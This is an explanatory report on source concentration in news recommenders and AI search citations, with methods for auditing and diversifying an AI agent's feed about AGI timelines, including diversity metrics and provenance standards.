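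Concentration varied a lot between searches. Search terms brought up 19 outlets on average. A search for "Rex Tillerson", then the US secretary of state, brought up 38, but the *New York Times* and CNN supplied 75.2% of the appearances.

Left-leaning articles outnumbered right-leaning ones by 3.2 to 1 in the box and by 2.2 to 1 in a much larger database of online news on the same subjects. So much of the imbalance probably existed before Google selected any articles, though most articles in the database came from outlets with no political rating.

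*Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared Apple News's Trending Stories, which software compiled, with its Top Stories, which editors chose, over two months in 2019. The top three outlets supplied 45.2% of the trending stories and 23.7% of the editors' picks. The two lists used almost the same number of outlets, 83 and 87, so counting outlets would not have revealed the difference. The paper also describes an earlier audit of Google News, in which five outlets supplied 49% of 1,653 recommended stories. Editors' choices can be concentrated too, as in an earlier British study of Apple's Top Stories, where six publishers supplied 75% of the articles.

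### The Gini coefficient

Most of these audits, and the later ones of AI systems, measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, or Gini index, which runs from 0 (equal shares) towards 1. For n outlets, where outlet i appears xᵢ times and the average is x̄, the formula is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Suppose a feed has 12 stories, with 8 from one outlet, 3 from a second and 1 from a third. The differences between each pair of outlets are 5, 7 and 2, which add up to 14. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 28. With three outlets and an average of 4 stories, the denominator is 2 × 9 × 4 = 72, and the Gini coefficient is 28/72, or 0.39. It would be 0 if each outlet supplied four stories, and 0.67, the maximum for three outlets, if one supplied all 12.

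The coefficient can mislead because it usually covers only the outlets that appear, so a feed with a single outlet scores a perfect 0. For example, Trielli and Diakopoulos found that the search "united nations" returned only the UN's own website.

Adding outlets can also raise the Gini coefficient. If three new outlets with one story each join the feed in the example, the coefficient rises from 0.39 to 0.46 because more outlets now hardly appear. It rises even though the feed depends less on its largest outlet, whose share falls from 67% to 53%.

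### News citations from AI systems

Google has since begun putting Top Stories links inside many of its AI summaries, according to Press Gazette's *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*. Publishers that opt out of the summaries could lose those links too.

For *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang analysed 366,087 citations that 12 models gave in real conversations between March and May 2025. About 9% were to news sites.

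| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited news site | Reuters (22.8%) | indiatimes.com (4.3%) | BBC (3.2%) |
| Share of the top 20 news sites | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of news sites cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share of high-quality news sources | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Perplexity depended slightly less than Google on its top 20 sites but had a higher Gini coefficient, because it cited many more sites once or twice. Citations from OpenAI's models were the most concentrated on both measures. Licensing may be part of the reason, since OpenAI has agreements with the models' second and third most-cited outlets, the Associated Press and the *Financial Times*.

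OpenAI's models also cited the largest share of high-quality outlets, so concentration may come partly from avoiding low-quality ones. Relying on fewer outlets is reasonable when an agent is checking whether an event happened. It is less suitable for researching AI timelines, because much of the original material is on blogs and forums that a model might also avoid as low-quality.

People using these systems are unlikely to correct the concentration themselves. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, people preferred longer answers, but neither the political leaning nor the quality of the sources had a significant effect on their choice.

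In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared Google News with three models that had web search. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked the models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and sea-level rise. Over the week, Google News returned articles from an average of 19.8 outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 13.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The gap between Gemini and Google News could have arisen by chance.

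GPT-4o-mini was the only model that spread its links across outlets significantly less evenly than Google News did. The other two models linked to fewer outlets than Google News but spread their links about as evenly. All three models are now old, and the 24 topics were major public issues that many newspapers cover. Fewer outlets cover a narrower subject such as AI timelines.

### Newer audits

Later research has mostly found concentration too, though the amount depends on the comparison. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, used an index from competition regulation to compare how concentrated five AI systems' citations of news sites were with how concentrated visits to those sites were. In the median country, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as visits. Counting outlets with the same owner as one lowered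 the range to 1.11–1.79 times. Some of this concentration may be unavoidable, because AI systems cite only a few sources per answer.

The AI systems also ranked outlets more similarly than popularity alone would explain. The typical correlation between a system's ranking of outlets and their ranking by visits was 0.51. If two systems agreed only because both favoured popular outlets, their rankings should correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, but the correlation was 0.65. The same answer from two AI products is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, since both may have relied on the same outlets.

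On Chinese platforms, ownership has a large effect on which sites are cited. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that 24.4% of citations from Baidu's Wenxin were to sites owned by Baidu or closely tied to it, 13.7 times the share those sites received on other platforms. ByteDance's Doubao favoured ByteDance's sites by a similar factor.

Comparisons with ordinary search are less consistent. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent the same 12,000 queries to Google in 2024 and 2025 from locations around the world. Google's AI Overviews linked to rarely visited sites significantly less than its ordinary results did, and their text varied less. This seems to conflict with the more even spread that Zhang and colleagues found in AI search, but the two studies covered different products and queries, so it isn't clear which result would hold for questions about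 AI.

The topic of the questions can change which system looks more concentrated, so an audit of AI timelines would need its own measurements. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which covered consumer topics such as electronics and property, found a lower Gini coefficient for ChatGPT (0.68) than for Gemini (0.72). *Synthetic Sources?*, which covered politics, health and the environment, found a higher one for ChatGPT (0.65) than for Gemini (0.60).

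### How feedback works

These audits describe feeds at a single point in time, but feedback could make a feed more concentrated as people use it. When someone opens an item, the recommender, the software that chooses items for a news app or video site, counts that as a sign of preference and shows more from the same source. It collects no evidence about sources it never shows, so a source that starts with little exposure may never be shown enough to establish whether it is useful.

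A simple model shows how much luck can matter. Suppose a recommender chooses one of two equally good podcasts each day. Both start with a score of 1. The recommender picks at random, with each podcast's chance proportional to its score, then adds 1 to the score of the podcast it picked. After 100 days, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, and the chance that one podcast has filled at least 75 of the days is 51%. If the recommender had tossed a fair coin each day instead, that chance would be less than one in a million.

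This kind of feedback doesn't increase the average lean across many users. If one podcast starts with twice the other's score, it will fill two thirds of the days on average, however long the process runs. But individual feeds can end up far from that average, and if a vendor sends the same feed to every customer, a podcast's early luck affects all of them.

Stronger feedback can push every feed in the same direction. Suppose the software sets each podcast's share of the slots next month in proportion to the square of its current share. A podcast with 55% would get 60% the next month, then 69%, 83% and 96%. The result depends on how strongly the software rewards past use, and companies rarely publish that.

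Field studies have found little sign that feeds narrow in this way for individual users. Bandy and Diakopoulos found no personalisation in Apple's Trending Stories section. They paid people to take screenshots of it at the same moment and compared 83 of them with a control phone that had no user history. In 74, every headline matched. The other nine each had one extra headline, which had been on the control phone's previous list, so a delay in updating explains the difference.

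Other studies they review reached similar conclusions. One audit of Google News found only minor effects from personalisation, and another found that people with different politics received very similar stories. On Facebook, people's own choices did more than the ranking software to limit how much they saw from the other political side.

A feed that shows everyone the same stories could still concentrate on a few outlets through feedback. If many people read a story because it is on a trending list, their reading can keep it there. Apple's Trending Stories relied more heavily on a few outlets than the editors' picks did, which fits this explanation. But the audit didn't trace how stories got onto the list, and the difference may be due to editors deliberately varying their outlets.

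### Feedback in an agent's standing feed

An agent can reproduce this loop if it keeps a record of useful sources, for example by saving every site it cites and checking those sites first the next day. *Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) tested four agent designs on journalism tasks. In the design that made sources traceable through each stage, the agent rejected 71.7% of them. A list saved from that agent's citations would leave out most of the sources it had considered. The agent was probably right to reject many of them, but a page that is irrelevant to a question about chip exports today may be useful for a question about AGI next month.

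A note in an agent's memory, such as "most forecasters expect AGI around 2030", could plausibly steer the agent's next query towards that year, as a user's guess can.

There is less evidence that what an agent knows about its user narrows its sources. Minici and colleagues told the models whether the reader was rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left- or right-wing. None of the 16 combinations significantly changed the results. That is fairly reassuring, but they didn't test a year of saved conversations, which is a much stronger signal than a short description.

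The most direct evidence comes from the King's College London study by Omena and colleagues, in which GPT-4o reused about 55% of its sources. The model repeatedly used commercial sites such as TechTarget and DataCamp, and often relied on Reddit to explain how its own search worked. The researchers describe this default pattern as "once-trusted, always-trusted". When they challenged the model's credibility, it added new sources, including a Harvard library guide.

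However, reuse alone doesn't prove feedback. A search engine with a stable ranking will return many of the same pages for the same question even if the agent remembers nothing. Feedback should make reuse increase from round to round, and a single overall figure can't show whether reuse increased. The study also covered only one model and one subject.

An agent that reads everything on a fixed list avoids the feedback loop because it makes no choices that the software could treat as preferences. Its feed may be narrow, but it will be no narrower after 100 days than it was on the first day.

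The emotional side of human feedback also applies poorly to agents. Apple's editors picked more stories about policy, while its Trending Stories often featured celebrities and phrases such as "found dead" and "florida man". People may open these trending stories out of curiosity or alarm. An agent researching AI timelines has no such reason to open a shocking headline, though it may open a headline that closely matches its query. Human clicks can still affect the agent's feed indirectly, because podcasts need audiences and may invite guests who attract listeners.

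Feeds also reinforce themselves more slowly, through publishers' income. Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that people click only about one in twenty links in AI answers. Outlets that lose visitors may cut staff or close, leaving agents fewer sources to find. The researchers also calculated that if all visits from Google searches followed the citations in AI Overviews, their measure of US media concentration would rise by 33.3%, compared with 9.9% from the merger that put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026. This scenario is hypothetical, because they don't yet know whether visits will follow citations.

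### When AI-written pages return as sources

Agents' own writing can also re-enter their feeds. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos collected the pages that four AI search products cited in answer to 712 questions. They ran the text of 19,154 pages through an AI-writing detector, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

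The true shares may be higher. The detector made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. People may have written some of those articles, so the researchers couldn't be sure of the error rate.

Factually.co, one of the sites with the most AI-generated pages, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool". When an AI search product cites it, one AI system is using another's research as a source. The same could happen with AI timelines. Other agents can already find the AI-generated news item about the AI Futures Project's April update, which has "AGI" in its headline but refers to automated coding in its text.

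Like any other copy, even an accurate AI-generated summary of Kokotajlo's forecast adds a document to the feed but no forecaster.

Citing a wider range of sites may make this problem worse. The 25 most-cited sites accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Copilot had the most even spread of citations and the highest share of AI-generated pages, while ChatGPT had the least even spread and the lowest share. Four products are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a developer who tells an agent to cite more sites could easily get more machine-written summaries instead of more forecasters.

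### A daily briefing on AI

Suppose someone's agent prepares a daily briefing from three podcasts and two newsletters about AI. Each source publishes eight items a month, so the Gini coefficient across outlets is 0. But the podcasts share guests, and the newsletters discuss the podcasts. If each of the 40 items reports one person's forecast, the forecasts might come from only ten people, with four appearing seven times each and the other six appearing twice. Those four would supply 70% of the forecasts, and the Gini coefficient across people would be 0.30.

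Similarly, in November 2026 Patel interviewed Christiano on his podcast, and Mowshowitz then wrote an essay about the episode. An agent following both Patel and Mowshowitz would have received much of the same conversation twice, from what looked like two independent sources.

The briefing could narrow further if the agent finds new sources through recommendations. Suppose it adds any writer whom its current sources mention at least five times in a month. Friends and frequent guests of the five shows would qualify quickly. A researcher who expects AGI in 2070 and writes an unknown blog would have almost no chance of being added, however good their argument.

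The agent's archive can add to the repetition. If the agent saves each daily briefing alongside the original items, after 30 days the archive will hold 40 original items and 30 of the agent's own summaries. When someone asks what experts expect, the agent might find one of its summaries before it finds the experts' own statements. If the owner publishes the briefings as a newsletter, other people's agents can find them too.

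People who cite one another don't always agree, though, and their disagreements can bring in new views. On Patel's podcast, Erdil argued against Kokotajlo's much earlier forecast. An agent that read a newsletter attacking the LEAP survey would still learn that the survey exists, and could then read it. An agent that starts with a few sources can therefore find a wider range by following their criticisms back to the original work.

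No published study appears to have followed a standing feed on AI long enough to see whether it narrows. Even if it doesn't, the preference for recent news may push some forecasts out. Articles less than a day old made up 83.5% of appearances in Google's Top Stories. An unchanged forecast, such as a LEAP panelist's spring forecast of 2050, will soon disappear from the briefing unless the agent keeps a record of it. Memory can therefore preserve views that are no longer news, although it can also keep an agent relying on old sources.

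## How to audit and correct a feed

An auditor checking whether a feed skews an agent's answers about AI timelines has to start with a record of every search, because the answers cite only a small part of what the agent retrieves. With that record, the auditor can count the independent forecasts in the feed, compare them with a reference population and test how much the feed changes the agent's answer.

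### What to record

The agent's software should save an entry for every page a search returns, including pages the agent never opens. This table shows an entry for the October 2026 article that gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's new date for AGI. The article is real, but the search is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Query and time | "Kokotajlo AGI forecast", 13 October 2026, 09:14 |
| Search service and rank | Service A, first of ten results |
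| What happened | The agent opened the page |
| Publication date | 12 October 2026 |
| Date of the forecast | January 2026 |
| Who made the forecast | Kokotajlo according to the article, but the date probably came from Lifland's assumptions |
| Milestone | AGI in the headline, superintelligence in the text |
| Original source | The AI Futures Project's website |

For other pages, the third row might show that the agent didn't open the page, that the site blocked the agent or that the price was above the agent's limit. These details help the auditor find the cause of a skew. If late forecasts keep appearing in the results but cost too much, a bigger budget would help. If they never appear, the agent needs a different query or search service.

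Software can usually fill in the first four rows. The other four require a person or a model to read the page and make a judgement, so they are more likely to be wrong. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a review of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between links that software records, links that someone infers later, and links that the agent declares. A citation is only a declaration, which they consider the weakest evidence because a model can cite a passage it didn't use.

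To find out which pages changed the answer, the auditor has to run the agent again with one page removed and compare the results, because even a complete log doesn't show this. A page can also change an answer without supporting it. For example, a headline that names the wrong milestone could easily do so.

Who keeps the log also matters. Researchers compared search logs with citations in 13,929 answers that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models gave to real users in March and April 2025. They defined the "attribution gap" as the number of relevant pages in a model's log minus the number it cited. For a typical question about current affairs, they estimated a gap of 3.1 pages for Perplexity's Sonar models, 3.0 for Google's Gemini models and 0.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o models.

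About 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were missing from its log, so either the model cited them from memory or OpenAI left some pages out of the log. The researchers think the log was incomplete, so GPT-4o's small gap probably doesn't mean it cited nearly everything it read. Gemini cited nothing in 92% of its answers, and its log showed no search for 34%.

These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents. But an auditor who relies on a company's log can't tell whether the model cited its sources well or the log left out the ones it didn't cite. People who run their own agents can avoid this problem by saving the search API's response before it reaches the model.

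### What provenance standards can prove

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a technical standard for recording where data came from. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2013) describes its three basic classes. An entity is a thing such as an article, an activity is something that produces or changes an entity, such as editing, and an agent is the person, organisation or software responsible. A record can show what an entity quotes or revises, what its primary source is, and when it appeared and stopped being valid.

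In their example, Derek publishes a blog post based on government crime data. Monica rewrites it for a wider audience, and John then quotes both posts. John seems to have two sources, but the record shows that both come from Derek's analysis. An agent could use the same kind of record to find that two articles about AGI rest on one forecast.

PROV can't show whether the analysis was right or whether Monica summarised it correctly. Wang and colleagues point out that PROV has no relation for one text supporting or contradicting another, and they propose adding both. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to cover what AI agents do in a workflow. But the descriptions of the tracing systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed, including PROV-AGENT, mention no protection against later changes to the record, so anyone relying on the record has to trust whoever holds it.

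The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for attaching signed "Content Credentials" to media. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes, and digitally signs it along with details such as the file's creation time. Anyone can then check whether the file has changed since it was signed and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

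C2PA says that a valid credential doesn't make the content true. The history it records can be incomplete, people can remove a credential, and a page without one isn't necessarily suspect. A signed podcast transcript could prove that the show published those words, but the transcription software may still have missed a "don't" that the guest said.

Text is harder to sign than a photograph because people copy parts of it. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the standard's three methods for text, one of which hides the credential in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another software library, describes this method as the specification's last resort. A journalist who rewords a forecast creates new text, so the original credential wouldn't carry over.

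Some payment systems for agents also use hashes. FORA Protocol's *Open Transaction Protocol for AI Content Access*, a promotional page, describes a system in which an agent receives a signed offer, pays, checks the delivered page against a hash and opens a dispute if they don't match. This could protect a buyer who pays for one essay and receives another, but it wouldn't reveal that an essay misquotes a forecaster, because the hash would still match.

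A feed can pass all these checks and still be unrepresentative. For example, six signed copies of one early forecast are all authentic but contain only one person's view.

### Counting the origins

Suppose a feed has twelve documents about when AGI will arrive, and an auditor traces them to five original forecasts. Six documents come from one forecast, three from another, and one from each of the other three. The feed contains more than one independent view, but even a count of five overstates its variety because half the documents repeat the same forecast.

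Entropy measures how evenly the documents are spread. If pᵢ is the share of documents that come from origin i, the formula is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The shares here are 1/2, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, so H is about 1.31. That number is hard to interpret because entropy isn't proportional to the number of origins. Twelve equally common origins have an entropy of 2.48 and six have 1.79, so halving the number lowers the entropy by only 28%. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) describes a solution from ecology, which is to raise e to the power of H. This gives 12 and 6 for the two even feeds and about 3.7 for the invented one, so the invented feed is about as varied as one with 3.7 equally common origins.

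The inverse Simpson index, 1 / Σ pᵢ², gives more weight to the largest origins. The sum of the squared shares is 1/3, which is the chance that two documents drawn at random with replacement have the same origin. The effective number of origins is therefore 3.0.

Both measures belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

A higher q gives more weight to common origins. For q = 1 the formula doesn't work directly, but its limit is e^H.

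| q | What it measures | Effective number of origins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain count | 5 |
| 1 | Exponential of entropy | 3.7 |
| 2 | Inverse Simpson index | 3.0 |
| Infinity | 1 divided by the largest share | 2.0 |

*Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) explains that the plain count gives rare and common members equal weight, while the last measure depends only on the most common one. An auditor looking for missing minority views should report the plain count. The inverse Simpson index is more useful to an auditor worried that copies are making one forecast look like a consensus.

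These numbers are valid only if the five forecasts are independent. If two of the forecasters built their estimates on the same model of AI progress, even 3.0 is too high. The effective number also doesn't depend on the predicted dates. Five forecasters who all expect AGI before 2030 would get the same score as five who expect it in five different decades.

### Distance from a reference population

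To detect a lean, the auditor has to compare the forecast dates in the feed with those in a reference population. If the two most repeated forecasts put AGI before 2035 and the other three put it later, then 75% of the documents but only 40% of the original forecasts predict AGI before 2035, compared with half the people in the reference population.

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, use the Jensen–Shannon distance to make this kind of comparison for news recommenders. Let P be the shares in the reference population, Q the shares in the feed and M the average of the two. The distance is:

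D = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two have no category in common. In the example, M is 62.5% early and 37.5% late when the auditor counts documents, which gives a distance of 0.22. Counting each origin once lowers the distance to 0.09. The distance doesn't show which way the feed leans, so the auditor should also report the shares. Here, the feed leans early by document and slightly late by origin.

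RADio also weights each item by 1 divided by its rank, since people are less likely to read items further down a list. The first item counts as 1, the second as 1/2 and the twelfth as 1/12. With the same twelve documents, early forecasts get 91% of the weight and the distance rises to 0.40 if the three late forecasts are at the bottom of the list. If the late ones are at the top, early forecasts get 41% and the distance is 0.08.

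For agents, it is better to weight pages using a log of what the agent opened than to assume the weights. If the agent opened the first, fourth and ninth pages, the auditor can give those pages full weight and count the others only for the snippets the agent received.

Small feeds often differ from the population by chance, so a large distance doesn't prove bias. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested recommenders on articles from MSN News, a random selection scored 0.26 on the measure of political representation, about twice the score of the four trained recommenders, even though random selection favours nobody. About 15% of random samples of twelve independent forecasts from the evenly split population would be at least as lopsided as 9 to 3. An auditor should therefore compare the feed's distance with the distances of many random samples of the same size.

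### Separating the feed, the label and chance

A skewed feed doesn't necessarily change the agent's answer. To measure its effect on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, researchers could ask one model the same question with different feeds. The question should define AGI and ask for the years by which the model gives it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

In the first stage, auditors would collect the feeds, repeating each search several times. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that a study with one run per occasion can't separate random variation from a real change in an AI product's sources, however many occasions it covers. They asked ChatGPT 100 questions on 12 occasions over six days, asking each question three times per occasion. On average, two answers from the same occasion shared 30% of their combined sites, and two from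 different days shared 28%. Differences between runs on the same occasion accounted for 66% of the variation in whether a site appeared, while the day and occasion accounted for less than 4%. The researchers' company sells this kind of measurement, but their result is a reason for caution about such figures, including the company's own.

An auditor should be equally careful about saying that an agent "never finds" a source. If an agent doesn't find the LEAP survey in three runs, its chance of finding it in any one run could still be as high as 63%. After 30 runs without it, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

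In the second stage, researchers would turn off live search and give the model saved documents. One feed might come from a set of podcasts and newsletters and another from a random sample of the reference population. Both feeds would have the same number and length of documents. Researchers would test three versions of each feed, one with the real outlet names, one with no names, and one with the names swapped between early and late forecasts. They would also run the model with no documents to see what it answers from training alone.

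*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) swapped source names carefully. It paired items that met the same requirements when judged without their sources, and replaced mentions of the source in each title and snippet with "the website". It then put the real or swapped name in the address field and showed every pair in both orders. A timelines test could swap outlets in the same way but keep the forecasters' names, since who made a forecast is useful evidence. Some forecasts would still be recognisable, and a model may well identify *AI 2027* from its text.

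The next table has invented results. Each figure is the average 50% date from 20 runs.

| Feed | Names hidden | Real names | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts and newsletters | 2033 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Random sample of forecasters | 2039 | 2037 | 2041 |

When the names are hidden, the podcast feed leads to a date six years earlier, so this difference must come from the documents or from chance. Swapping the names without changing the text moves the date by three years in one feed and four in the other.

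If single runs have a standard deviation of four years, chance would make two averages of 20 runs each differ by more than about 2.5 years only 5% of the time. On that assumption, the effects of both the feed and the names are probably real. With one run of each, the threshold would be about 11 years, and chance could easily explain all of these differences.

More runs on the same documents can't show how next month's episodes of the same podcasts would affect the results. The researchers would need to collect each kind of feed on several occasions and treat each collection as a separate case. They would also need to repeat the test with other models.

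### What the remedies can do

Using several search services gives an agent a wider range of pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages that ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Copilot cited for the same prompts on 6 June 2026. Even on the prompt where they agreed most, the average pair of services shared only about 3% of their combined pages. ChatGPT cited about 18 pages per prompt and Copilot between four and five, so an agent that pooled all the pages would get about 40% of them from ChatGPT and 10% from Copilot. Taking the same number of pages from each service would prevent this imbalance. But different pages can repeat the same forecast, so a wider range of pages may not correct a bias about AI timelines.

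Searching separately for each view targets the problem more directly. *MULTI3IR* (2026) tested three retrieval systems on open-ended questions and found that the top 20 documents mostly represented a single perspective. When the researchers searched with a description of each perspective and took results from each search in turn, they found documents that the original query had missed.

For AI timelines, an agent could search for "AGI before 2030", "AGI after 2050", "why AGI may never arrive" and "why AGI is a confused concept". *DIVERGE* (2026) describes a way to write such queries automatically, in which a model takes an answer written from one viewpoint, writes a question that the answer would fit and searches with that question. Having software run a fixed set of searches is probably safer than telling the agent to look for opposing evidence, which helped one model and hurt another in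 Xiao and Yu's experiment. However, no search can find forecasts of a late arrival that nobody published.

An agent that finds opposing documents may still neglect them when it writes its answer. *MODS* (2025) gives two reasons: models often ignore text in the middle of a long prompt, and they may disregard documents that contradict what they learned in training. Its system looks in each document separately for arguments for "yes" and for "no", then combines the results. The resulting summaries of debatable questions covered more perspectives. This method requires more model calls, but it seems a good fit for AI timelines, where one long essay could easily dominate a summary.

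Quotas would reserve part of the feed for each view. *D-RDW* (2025) compared a news recommender's top 20 articles with target values for diversity. The recommender's lists were among those that departed most from the mix of political parties in the available articles, so a recommender can change the mix substantially. Whether that is an improvement depends on the target. The test didn't measure what readers concluded. A quota based on predicted dates for AGI would need a separate place for people who reject the concept, because they give no date.

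Another option is to read surveys before individual statements, since publication bias should affect surveys less. No experiments seem to have tested whether this order improves agents' answers. Surveys go out of date quickly, so an agent should check for newer statements and label them as individual views.

Reweighting can correct for copies even when nobody knows the inclusion probabilities that a full correction requires. In the twelve-document feed, giving each of the six copies a weight of 1/6 and each of the three copies a weight of 1/3 makes every origin count once, which lowers the early share from 75% to 40%. Removing the copies before the model reads them is safer, because telling models to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Removing copies doesn't correct for which forecasters published.

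The agent can also report a range with its sources, which is useful even if the feed is imperfect. It could tell the student considering a law degree that forecasts run from Kokotajlo's, which gives a better than even chance that AI will beat any human expert before 2029, to the LEAP experts' median of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. It should add that these forecasts use different definitions and that the LEAP figure is from the spring. The student would then learn that informed people disagree by decades, which they couldn't tell from an answer of "around 2031". But if the feed lacks forecasters who expect later dates, the range will be too narrow, so the agent should also mention which groups it couldn't find.

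### False balance

These remedies could give a weak or rare view as much space as a widely held one. Suppose 5% of forecasters think AGI will never arrive. If an agent runs one search for each of four views, including this one, and takes three documents from each search, a quarter of its feed will present this view. A reader could easily conclude that the view is five times as common as it is.

How much space a feed should give each view depends on the outlet's goals. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures of news diversity based on media organisations' goals, and RADio later built on them. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) also distinguishes general variety from diversity that serves a democratic purpose. In Vrijenhoek and colleagues' framework, an outlet should represent views in proportion to the available articles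 if it wants to help people take part in democracy, give them equal space if it wants to encourage debate, and reverse the usual proportions if it wants to challenge the status quo.

An agent can avoid most false balance by searching for each view equally, then giving each one space in proportion to how many people hold it. Rare views need a separate search, or the agent may never find their best arguments. The answer can then say, for example, that about 5% of forecasters hold a view and give their reasons in a sentence or two. If no survey shows how common a view is, the agent should say so rather than estimate its popularity from the number of pages it found.

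Proportional reporting suits open questions, such as when AGI will arrive, where a rare forecast may turn out to be right. But an agent doesn't need to balance Kokotajlo's own post against an article that misreports it.

### Which population to compare with

Someone also has to decide whose proportions the agent should use. In this invented example, the twelve-document feed is 75% early, and the auditor compares it with three groups.

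| Reference population | Share expecting AGI before 2035 | Distance from the feed |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 50% | 0.22 |
| The public | 20% | 0.48 |
| People with the best recent forecasting record | 80% | 0.05 |

The feed's predictions are much earlier than the public's, but slightly later than those of the most accurate forecasters. Correcting the feed towards one group would make it less representative of the other.

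Real groups disagree too. On LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks, the public's median date was nine years later than the superforecasters'.

The choice of reference population is fairly easy if someone asks what a particular group thinks. A question about expert opinion calls for a survey of experts, and a question about public support for slowing AI development calls for a poll of the public. The student who asks when AGI will arrive wants the most accurate forecast, so past accuracy is the most relevant standard in principle. But the company leaders who did best by Todd's scoring may not forecast the 2040s as well. Ranking forecasters by past accuracy also leaves very few people in the reference population, so one person's change of mind could make an unchanged feed look skewed.

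For a question like this, an auditor should report the feed's distance from each group and explain what each comparison means. The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the feed, because otherwise someone who wants to call it fair, or biased, could probably find a population that supports that verdict.
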